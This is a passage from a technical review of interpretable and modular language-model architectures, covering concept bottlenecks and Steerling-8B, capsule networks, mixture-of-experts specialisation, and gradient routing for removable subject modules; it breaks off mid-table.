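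The main possible drawback is weaker recombination, which Oskin did not measure. If a network relies on shared parts to handle new combinations, one that shares almost nothing may fail on them while doing just as well on ordinary text.

The penalty could also leave gaps like those that absorption causes in sparse dictionaries. Suppose a general detector is active on 25 percent of tokens, and a specific one is active on a fifth of those, or 5 percent of all tokens. Their squared correlation is 0.16. If the general detector goes silent whenever the specific one is active, the squared correlation drops to 0.01. The penalty is therefore lower when a "royalty" detector is silent on kings, as long as another unit detects them. Anyone who edited the "royalty" unit would then miss the kings. Nobody has checked whether this happens in Oskin's models.

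### Prototypes as channels

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi et al., 2026) replaces attention and keeps the MLP layers unchanged. Each layer has 32 prototypes, learned vectors that each control a separate channel. A token writes to each channel in proportion to how well it matches that channel's prototype, and the channel keeps a running average of what tokens have written to it. Later tokens read from the channels through a similar matching process.

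Older information in each channel fades at a rate learned during training. If a channel multiplies old weights by 0.9 at every step, a token's weight halves about every 6.6 tokens. Channels where information fades quickly tended to handle punctuation and common small words.

Averaging favours specialised channels, because two unrelated concepts in one channel would blur together. To test whether the channels specialised, Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the ten passages that activated each prototype most strongly and rate from 1 to 10 how clearly one theme stood out. Prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the best set of sparse autoencoder features from an ordinary transformer and 5.0 for that transformer's attention heads. The lead is modest, and the test is weak because GPT-5.1 read only the strongest examples. It also found an average of almost four unrelated themes per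 prototype, so a name like "female" is at best approximate.

The editing results are more useful. The team disabled or scrambled a prototype linked to a concept, then measured how much the probability of a related word and the model's perplexity changed.

| Word | Largest change in probability | Average change in probability | Largest change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | −16.6% | −3.1% | +0.3% |
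| "girls" | −10.7% | −2.4% | +0.3% |
| "COVID" | −22.0% | −4.5% | +5.6% |
| "New Zealand" | −21.5% | −10.0% | +3.5% |
| "mental" | −2.2% | −0.7% | 0.0% |

The average effects are small, even though the team used the largest fall for each sentence when it had tested several prototypes or training runs, so these edits weaken a concept but don't come close to removing it. Perplexity can also miss off-target effects, because it could stay almost the same while predictions about a closely related subject changed a lot. For example, scrambling a prototype linked to "male" raised the probability of "women" by as much as 17 percent. Anyone editing the model would therefore need to know how the prototypes interact as well as what each one represents.

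The architecture is also somewhat less accurate than an ordinary transformer. In the largest comparison, with 12 layers and about 250 million training tokens, its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the transformer. A language model acting as judge nevertheless preferred this architecture's text. Yordanov and colleagues found a COVID prototype in more than one training run, which is encouraging for editing that concept. But the prototypes are learned without human labels, so there may be no prototype for the concept an editor wants to change.

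## Routing predictions through a layer of named concepts

Unlike prototypes, the concepts in a concept bottleneck model are chosen and named by people before training. The network makes its prediction from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020.

### Concepts between the input and the answer

The model is a chain of two functions:

x → c → y

The first part of the model turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list c with one number per concept. The second part predicts the answer y from that list. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes training with two losses, one for errors in the concepts and one for errors in the answer. Suppose a fruit classifier uses the concepts "small", "round" and "striped", and mistakes a watermelon for an apple because it set "small" to 0.9. A person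 can find the mistake in the list, change the value to 0 and get a new prediction.

Someone has to label every training example for every concept, though, and 10,000 photographs with 100 concepts need a million labels. The network also loses any information the concepts don't capture. With these three concepts, it couldn't use colour to tell a cherry from a grape. Later models that generate data add a second, unlabelled channel for the missing information.

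Another problem is leakage, in which a concept's value carries more information than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its value might be 0.90 in articles about men's sport and 0.95 in articles about women's. Both values correctly indicate sport, but the second function can use the difference between them. Turning "sports" down would then also change the model's predictions about gender. One remedy is to train the second function on the correct concept labels instead of the first function's outputs, so that it never learns to use such differences.

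Automatic labelling is cheaper, but it introduces its own errors. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested bottlenecks added to networks after training, some of them with labels from vision-language models. Several methods did only marginally better with meaningful concepts than with random ones. High accuracy on the final task did not guarantee faithful concept values, so it is weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly. Systematic labelling errors were one cause of the unfaithful values.

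### A concept list for a language model

Madsen and colleagues extend the bottleneck to text in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which sells such models and in June 2026 introduced Clarity, the product through which it offers Steerling. Most of the evidence about the model comes from the company.

No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so the team built one with a system called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks and had a language model, Mistral Small, write 10 to 15 short tags for each, which produced 14 million distinct tags. An algorithm grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, and the team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters. Mistral Small named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left a little over 33,000 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts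 and used it to label about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels are rough. When the smaller model labeled chunks it had not trained on, a language model rated the relevance of the chosen concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present. Nearly all of the concepts are topics. Of the final 33,732 labels, about 80 describe tone and eight concern AI alignment, so an auditor looking for signs of deception would have few named concepts to check.

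To test the names on people, the team collected each concept's most characteristic words. They ranked a word w for a concept c by its lift:

lift = P(w | c) / P(w)

A word has a lift of 50 if it makes up one in 10,000 words overall but one in 200 in chunks labelled with the concept. Nine people saw only these words for a sample of 100 concepts and wrote their own names for the concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their 303 responses, and that they were incoherent or noisy in 17 percent.

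Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them. This is good evidence that Atlas's names suit the words in the training text, but nobody in the study looked at the model, so it doesn't show that the corresponding parts of Steerling mean the same thing.

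### Splitting a score into contributions

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. At each position, the transformer produces a final list of activations, h. An ordinary model multiplies h by a table of output weights to get a score for every possible token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

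The named part, k, adds up the directions of the known concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part, u, does the same for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. If W_y holds the output weights for token y, its score splits in the same way:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h has two numbers, (3, 2), and the model is choosing between "doctor" and "coach", with output weights (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). The known concept "medicine" is active at 0.8 along (2, 0), and "sport" at 0.5 along (0, 2). One unknown concept is active at 0.5 along (2, 1). Multiplied by their activations, the three vectors add up to (2.6, 1.5), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.5).

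| Contribution | "doctor" | "coach" |
|---|---|---|
| "Medicine" | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| "Sport" | 0 | 1.0 |
| Unknown concept | 1.0 | 0 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total score | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Score with "medicine" set to zero | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If these were the only possible words, "doctor" would have a probability of 92 percent. Setting "medicine" to zero reduces this to 52 percent, partly by raising the score of "coach", which "medicine" had been lowering. In Steerling, subtracting a concept about publishing also made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Steerling's suppression method therefore subtracts only positive contributions from the scores, and also pushes the activations inside the transformer away from the concept. In the example, subtracting only the positive contribution would leave the score of "coach" at 0.5 and reduce the probability of "doctor" to 71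 percent.

The editor must also hold the residual at its old value. The residual is everything the concepts don't explain, so recalculating it after the edit would put back what the editor had removed.

This also makes an exact split easy to get. Before any edit, the three parts always add up to h, so the split doesn't change the output. One could divide the final activations of any ordinary transformer just as exactly by choosing any list of directions and calling the rest a residual. The split is informative only if training makes the model's predictions depend substantially on the named concepts.

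### Making the model use its concepts

Steerling trains on four losses. The first is the usual error in predicting hidden tokens. The second compares the known concepts with Atlas's labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk, the model combines its values k_t at the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.86. The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correct known concepts leave over, which keeps the residual small. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training also drops some of the residual at random so the model can't rely on it too heavily.

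To limit leakage, the team at first replaced the model's known concepts with the labelled ones every time, and later half the time. When they reduced this substitution to zero while pretraining a smaller model, its general ability stayed intact, but the concepts' directions matched their names much less well. No labels are available when people use Steerling, so the team removed the substitution during a shorter second stage of training, which brings back the pressure towards leakage. None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly.

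### The cost of the concept layer

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described interpretability as a "fixed tax" on performance. Madsen and colleagues tested this with next-token and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the performance penalty did not grow with scale. In the fitted curves for next-token models, ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 13 percent without the layer and 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11 and 15 percent.

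The steeper improvement with the layer is partly an artefact. The same concept list makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models but 4 percent in Steerling, which puts the small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. The comparison also has no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer, so the layer's effect on loss at that size is an extrapolation. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted by the best fit to the smaller models.

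All four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased in the smaller models. The table compares the predictions for Steerling with its results. A language model compared each concept's name with the tokens its direction favours most, to measure how well directions match names.

| Measure | Predicted | After the second stage | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
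| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the score outside the residual | 91.5% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between directions and names, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk, so predicting "absent" is nearly always right. With about eight labels per chunk, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more useful figure. When the model compares text that has a known concept with text that lacks it, it ranks the text with the concept higher 96.2 percent of the time.

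For the same amount of computation, larger models separated the known and unknown parts better, but more training data improved the match between directions and names. During Steerling's own pretraining, the two parts became more dependent on each other in the final third, and instruction tuning later increased this dependence further.

The base Steerling model averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8, which puts Steerling about 10 percent behind in relative terms. It beat LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B but was almost 16 points behind OLMo 2. The gap was much wider after instruction tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent and five of these models averaged 45.4. Because Steerling was trained with less computation and on a different mix of data, we can't tell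 from these comparisons how much of the gap comes from the concept layer.

### Steering with named concepts

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the team adds the concept's direction to the activations in several transformer layers, much as others do with dictionary features. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each 128-token continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

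| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Evidently, having a named direction at the end of the network did not ensure that earlier layers would respond to it. The second stage therefore included some training with added concept directions, which rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing its characteristic words. In a smaller comparison, this training raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little effect on general benchmarks.

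Steering still did no better overall than the simple prompt had done before the second stage. The judge, Mistral Small, had also written the concept names, and the quality score would miss many off-target effects.

An outside test was more discouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling descriptions of medical cases and checked whether it recognised those that needed urgent attention. They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. On cases written by a physician, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into misses. Changing random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and introduced 29, a difference that was not statistically significant.

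That best setting switched the hazard concepts off, the opposite of what their names suggest. But Steerling was a poor choice for this task. Before any editing, it flagged 35 percent of the hazardous cases and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so an edit had little correct judgement to bring out. Basu and colleagues also describe the concept list as medical, but only about 8 percent of its concepts are. The experiment shows that naming a concept doesn't guarantee a useful edit, but it is weaker evidence about subjects that Steerling handles well.

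### How much of the prediction has a name

Guide Labs calls Steerling "inherently interpretable", a term Madsen and colleagues define narrowly. The parts to which an output is attributed must be used in computing it, correctly predict the effects of edits, have accurate descriptions and account for enough of the output. The edits must also be of a kind that training prepared the model for. The team explicitly doesn't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head.

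Even by this definition, the main coverage figure, 87.6 percent in the table, is hard to interpret because it combines known and unknown concepts. In the "doctor" example, the two kinds of concept together contribute 2.6 of the 3.0 points, or 87 percent, but named concepts contribute only 53 percent. A model could have the same 87 percent with almost no contribution from named concepts.

Each unknown concept has a direction that researchers can inspect and use for steering. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 from the roughly 100,000. But someone still has to work out what each one means after training, which a list of named concepts was supposed to make unnecessary.

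Ismail and colleagues' earlier design had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. When Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36 to 31 percent, so they kept it. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the model may need the residual more during training than afterwards.

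A larger limitation is that the concept layer comes after all 32 transformer blocks, so it describes their output but not how they computed it. For the question about the capital of Dallas's state, a large contribution from a concept for Texan cities would explain why "Austin" scored well at the last step, but not whether the model had first identified Texas or had memorised the answer. The layer can name the features at the end of a hierarchy while the earlier ones remain as tangled as in any other transformer.

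### Whether accuracy has to suffer

In June 2026, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. Their theory describes what makes a model interpretable to a user who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It sets three conditions:

- The model's score for a concept must rise whenever the user would judge that the concept applies more strongly.
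- Changing the input in a way that leaves every shared concept the same must leave the output the same.
- The model must combine concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

Designers can build these conditions into the architecture or add terms to the training loss that penalize breaking them. For the second condition, Barbiero and colleagues compare the directions that change the output with those that change the concepts. With one concept and one output, the penalty is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the concept changes along (1, 0) and the output changes along (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, because most of the output's change lies outside the concept's direction.

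The second condition gets easier to meet as the list of concepts grows. Steerling's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If a model of that size scored 4,096 concepts in independent directions, any change to its activations would alter at least one score, so every possible output would meet the condition. The first condition wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it fixes the direction in which a score must move but not the amount, and leakage occurs through small differences in amount. A long list could therefore satisfy both conditions while the concepts carried a good deal of unnamed information.

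The third condition leaves even more freedom. If c is a concept's score and v stands for all the features that the concepts don't capture, the output could be:

θ₁(v) × c + θ₀(v)

For any fixed v this is a straight line in c, so the condition holds. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, the model could use one line for red apples and another for green ones. Only the second condition prevents v from setting θ₁ to zero and determining the whole answer through θ₀, which would leave the named concept with no effect.

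Barbiero and colleagues add a residual model to the interpretable one so that the network can still learn its full range of functions. They either shield the interpretable part from the residual or require the residual to preserve the interpretable properties. They report that language models designed this way match the performance of equivalent opaque models with no loss of interpretability.

If this result holds more widely, designers could satisfy the formal conditions without giving up accuracy. It doesn't show that named concepts are enough for accurate predictions. Steerling's small-scale test suggests that they aren't yet, because accuracy fell without the residual even though the model still had its unknown concepts. The most informative comparison would remove both the residual and the unknown concepts and measure how much accuracy remains.

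## Assembling networks from modules and part-whole structures

A list of active concepts doesn't record how they fit together, so it is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argued that connectionist models, the neural networks of the time, had no representations whose parts combine by rule, as words do in a sentence.

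*Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma. If networks can't explain why people who understand one of the two sentences also understand the other, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of symbols, they aren't an alternative to one. The second outcome would still suit an engineer who wants parts to edit. Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already made many attempts to build structured representations in networks.

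### Binding fillers to roles

Paul Smolensky's answer, published in 1990, was to store structure with tensor products. A role is a position in a structure, such as "the one who loves", and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as John. Each has its own vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table that binds the two, and adding the tables gives the whole structure:

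M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ

Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the lover's role r₁ be (1, 0) and the loved one's role r₂ be (0, 1). The two sentences then have different tables:

John loves Mary: M = [1 0; 0 1]

Mary loves John: M = [0 1; 1 0]

Simply adding the vectors for the two names would give (1, 1) both times. To find the lover, multiply the table by that role:

M r₁ = f₁(r₁ · r₁) + f₂(r₂ · r₁)

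These roles are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), so r₁ · r₁ is 1, r₂ · r₁ is 0, and the result is exactly f₁. An editor can replace John with Anna by adding (Anna − John)r₁ᵀ to the table, which leaves the loved one unchanged. ROME makes the same kind of edit to a weight matrix, except that here the designer chose keys that don't overlap.

If the roles overlap, the fillers mix. With r₂ = (0.6, 0.8), multiplying M by r₁ to find the lover in "John loves Mary" gives John plus 0.6 times Mary. Someone who knows both roles can correct for this by multiplying M by (1, −0.75) instead, because its dot product with r₁ is 1 and with r₂ is 0. But no such correction exists for a role that is a weighted sum of the others, so two dimensions can't hold three roles whose fillers are all exactly recoverable.

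The tables also grow quickly. If each filler has 100 numbers and each role has ten, the table for "John loves Mary" has 1,000 numbers. "Anna knows that John loves Mary" uses that whole table as a filler, so its own table has 10,000. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's work among the attempts to meet the 1988 challenge and says it is unclear whether any of them had succeeded. As an engineering method, the basic scheme does allow local edits and new combinations, but only because a person chose the roles in advance.

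### Capsules and part-whole trees

Capsule networks are designed to learn part-whole structure from images. A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular thing, such as a mouth, is present, and its direction represents the thing's pose, which includes properties like position, size and orientation. Each capsule multiplies its vector by learned weights to predict the pose of every possible whole in the next layer. These predictions are called votes, and routing by agreement gives more weight to votes that match.

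Suppose an eye and a mouth both vote (1, 0) for the pose of a face. For a boat, the eye votes (0, 1) and the mouth votes (0, −1). One step of routing works as follows:

1. Each part divides its influence equally, giving a weight of 0.5 to each whole.
2. The weighted votes for the face add up to (1, 0), while those for the boat cancel out.
3. A squashing function keeps every length below 1. In the version 1 − e^(−length), the face gets a length of 0.63 and the boat stays at 0.
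4. The dot product of each vote with the result is 0.63 for the face and 0 for the boat. Softmax turns these scores into new weights of 0.65 and 0.35.

With the new weights, the face's length rises to 0.73. Repeating this should link each part to its whole and produce a parse tree, a diagram of which parts make up which objects.

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) looked for such trees in 121 versions of the original capsule design and found none. In one set of five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, routing hardly depended on the image, and capsules in the second and third layers effectively switched between fewer than two targets. Every capsule in the lowest layer was active on every image, so none could indicate whether a particular part was present. Rotating or stretching a digit also changed the capsules' lengths, which should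 have depended only on what was present in the image.

In the fourth layer, 63 percent of the capsules were dead, meaning almost never active, and in other networks the share reached 84 percent. A capsule's weight updates are proportional to its activation, so an inactive capsule stops learning and never recovers. Networks that gave every whole equal weight, without routing by agreement, classified images better.

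The best capsule variant reached 60.07 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with about 90 percent for the best conventional networks. Nobody had shown the original design working on ImageNet. Routing also takes a lot of computation, because every pair of capsules in neighbouring layers needs its own table of weights. The tests don't show that every later variant would fail, but Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems wherever softmax divides each capsule's influence.

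In 2021, Hinton proposed GLOM, a different way to represent part-whole trees. Each patch of the image has a vector for every level, such as nose, face and person. Patches that belong to the same face should settle on nearly identical vectors at the face level, and patches of the same nose should also match at the nose level. These nested islands of matching vectors represent the tree, so GLOM doesn't need capsules that are each reserved for one kind of object and stay inactive when it is absent. Hinton presented GLOM as an idea without a working system, so there were no results to compare with those of capsules.

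### Modules for questions and libraries of programs

Neural module networks give each module a function in advance, so the system doesn't have to discover the parts itself. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced them in 2016 for answering questions about images. For "What colour is the cube left of the sphere?", the system might find the sphere, shift attention to its left, find the cube there and describe its colour. Each step is a small network, and the system assembles them in a new order for each question. It can then reuse the sphere-finding module to answer questions that never occurred in training.

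Training the system requires a layout, which specifies the modules to connect, as well as the correct answer. The first version took the layout from a grammatical parser. Later versions learned to predict it, often from example layouts such as the programs that accompany CLEVR, a set of artificial images and questions.

Training on answers alone doesn't force a module to perform the function it is named for. The "find" module could pass on the colour as well as the location, and "describe" could just repeat the colour. In 2020, Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues found that modules' intermediate outputs often differed from what their names implied, and that training on the correct intermediate outputs helped. Concept bottlenecks have the same leakage problem, with the same expensive remedy.

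DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, builds its parts out of code. It starts with basic operations and a set of problems, and searches for short programs that solve the problems. It then looks for fragments that many solutions share and adds them to a library as new functions, which later programs can call. A neural network learns to predict which functions a new problem needs, partly by training on problems the system generates.

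The library makes the search much shorter. With 20 basic operations, there are about 4 quadrillion sequences of 12 operations. If adding five learned functions reduces the solution to four calls, there are only 25⁴, or 390,625, possible sequences. People can also read a learned function's definition and search the code for every program that calls it, so they know where to look for side effects when they change it. No method in the earlier sections offers this. But the learned functions have no names, the designer has to choose suitable basic operations, and the network that guides the search is as opaque as any other.

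### Whether experts have topics

Mixtures of experts are far more widely used than any of these designs, mainly because they save computation. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B*, an open language model, each layer has 128 experts and a router picks eight of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of the experts' outputs u, each multiplied by a router weight g:

y = Σ gⱼuⱼ

The experts are separate blocks of weights, so they would be convenient to edit individually if each specialized in its own subject. Results from recent studies conflict on whether they do.

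Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three Qwen3 layers. An active dictionary entry measures y along a pattern w and adds a constant c, so its activation splits exactly into one contribution per expert:

activation = Σ gⱼ(w · uⱼ) + c

In layer 30, the largest contribution averaged 51 percent of the positive total, while the largest router weight averaged 23 percent. Most entries depended heavily on one or two experts. A language model judged that 87 percent of the entries driven mainly by expert 50 were about Java, compared with 2 percent of entries sampled from other experts. Other experts covered geometry, front-end web code or punctuation. The team's label for expert 72, "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", combined two unrelated topics.

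Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) report in *RouterInterp* that such odd pairings are the rule. One expert, for example, handled both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices. They took the 20 dictionary entries that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. In both OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an expert's entries fell into about 11 groups on average. Random sorting would have given about 17, and they would expect one group for an expert that handled a single topic.

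They suggest two reasons. Unrelated topics can share an expert because they rarely occur together, as with features in superposition. Training also rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly, which can split a long document on one subject among many experts.

Requiring a single group seems too strict, because an expert that specializes in Java might have entries for imports, databases and phone apps spread across several groups. Lasy and colleagues also measured what sends tokens to an expert, whereas Zhuo and colleagues measured what the expert then adds, so an expert could have varied inputs and a more uniform output, as the "John" neuron did. Qwen3 also has two to four times as many experts per layer as the other two models, which leaves fewer topics for each.

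*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in whole subjects. The paper's automatic descriptions of experts mostly scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But the test was easy. It used ten strong examples of the expert at work and ten examples of other experts, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. On Lasy's harder test, where always answering "yes" scores 0.26, the paper's method scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss. Lasy's own descriptions scored 0.60 and 0.49, which still leaves a lot of routing unexplained.

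### Removing and replacing experts

Zhuo and colleagues expect that removing an expert will mainly affect the entries it drives, but they haven't tried removing one. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) provides the most direct test. It picked out the 16 experts most associated with each of six kinds of text, including mathematics, code and Arabic, and fixed its criteria before switching any of them off. A group counted as modular only if removing it damaged its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged every other kind at most a third as much as its own. For example, if removing the Arabic experts raised the loss on Arabic by 0.9, no other loss could rise by more than 0.3. By this standard, most of the apparent modularity disappeared. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) also argues that experts don't specialize by subject, because a "standing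 committee" of them serves all subjects.

Some narrower removals have worked. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) switched off one expert in a model with hundreds of small ones per layer. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) located experts for individual facts in GLM-4.5-Air. Switching them off left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language, though it could still answer the other 82 percent in at least one. The effect was fairly specific, since switching off the experts for a different question did only slightly more harm than switching off random ones.

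Models can also compensate for missing experts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the seven experts with the largest router weights from one layer of OLMoE at a time. OLMoE uses eight experts per token. The average loss rose by less than 0.1 in five of the six layers tested. In the last layer it rose by 0.43, mostly because of large errors on a minority of tokens. A large router weight is therefore poor evidence that the model needs an expert, and editing one expert could have little effect for the same reason.

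Experts may be the wrong units to divide a model into. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked individual neurons instead. Zeroing the top tenth for one subject badly damaged performance on tasks in that subject, while zeroing the same number of unimportant neurons had little effect. Other subjects also use some of these top neurons, so the set is necessary for its subject but not exclusive to it. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about studies that removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, or that switched refusals on and off through a few experts. These studies show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else.

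Training can encourage cleaner boundaries between modules. *EMO* (2026) restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. Because a document usually has one subject, groups of experts can specialise without subject labels, and the aim is for each group to work on its own. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) goes further by training one expert per subject separately and then combining them, so a developer can upgrade the mathematics expert without retraining the one for code. However, each added expert makes the model larger, and changing the base model requires retraining every expert.

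### Directing what each part learns

Gradient routing lets a developer decide where a network stores something without designing how it works. The network processes every example as usual, but a mask blocks some of the resulting weight updates:

change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

For text about viruses, the mask might be 1 for a few reserved neurons and 0 for the rest, so training on that text updates only the reserved neurons. Deleting them after training should then remove the model's knowledge of viruses.

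In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in its middle layers, the word "California" updated only one of the numbers in the residual stream. Raising that number made the model write about California. The words most closely aligned with that number also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although only "California" had been routed there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a part of the network has learned something useful for a subject, it also reduces the error on related text, so the rest of the network gets less training signal to learn the same thing.

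They then routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a larger model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary text, so the damage was not limited to virology. Brief training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. Even after further training on two virology examples, the loss on virology text was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

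Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the collateral damage by also training on some ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off, so the network learned to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer for biology. Removing these parts left the model worse at biology than filtering biology articles out of the training data did. Loss on other subjects was slightly higher, equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of the computation.

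They also measured how much retraining brought the biology back to the level of an ordinary model:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

A little retraining undid the ordinary unlearning, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment. With gradient routing, recovering the knowledge took about as long as it would have if the model had never seen the filtered articles.

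### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the method to several subjects at once. Its design, GRAM, adds four small modules to every MLP layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module but updates the shared weights only half the time. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

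With four modules, one GRAM training run gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each. Virology performance stayed the same when the other three modules were also on, although the model had never trained with all four active. LoRAs trained separately for each subject, a more common method, generally got worse when combined. GRAM's modules therefore combine better than separately trained LoRAs, at least for whole subjects.

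Across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models performed close to filtered models after removal, and their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased. In a smaller test on children's stories, the remaining abilities matched those of an ordinary model 94 percent of the way through training, compared with 96 percent for filtering.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when labels were incomplete. When only half the training data had labels, the filtered models were trained on the rest as if it were harmless. Their knowledge of the forbidden subjects matched that of an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training, compared with 60 percent for GRAM. Absorption is the likely reason, since unlabelled virology text tends to update the module that already handles virology. Shilov and colleagues measured how much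 knowledge still leaks into the remaining weights, using a small bilingual model whose Spanish they wanted to remove. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

The sixty percent includes general language ability as well as forbidden knowledge, because much of predicting any text is general language, which the shared weights have to learn anyway. Loss is therefore only a rough guide to danger, and neither team tested whether the models could help with an actual attack. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens, so a better-equipped attacker could recover more. They also don't know whether the separation survives instruction tuning, and some harmful and useful knowledge may overlap too much to separate. Anthropic, which collaborated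 on GRAM, calls the results preliminary and hasn't used the method in its production models.

### Who decides where the parts begin and end

In all these designs, people fix part of the division and training settles the rest.

| Approach | What people fix | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
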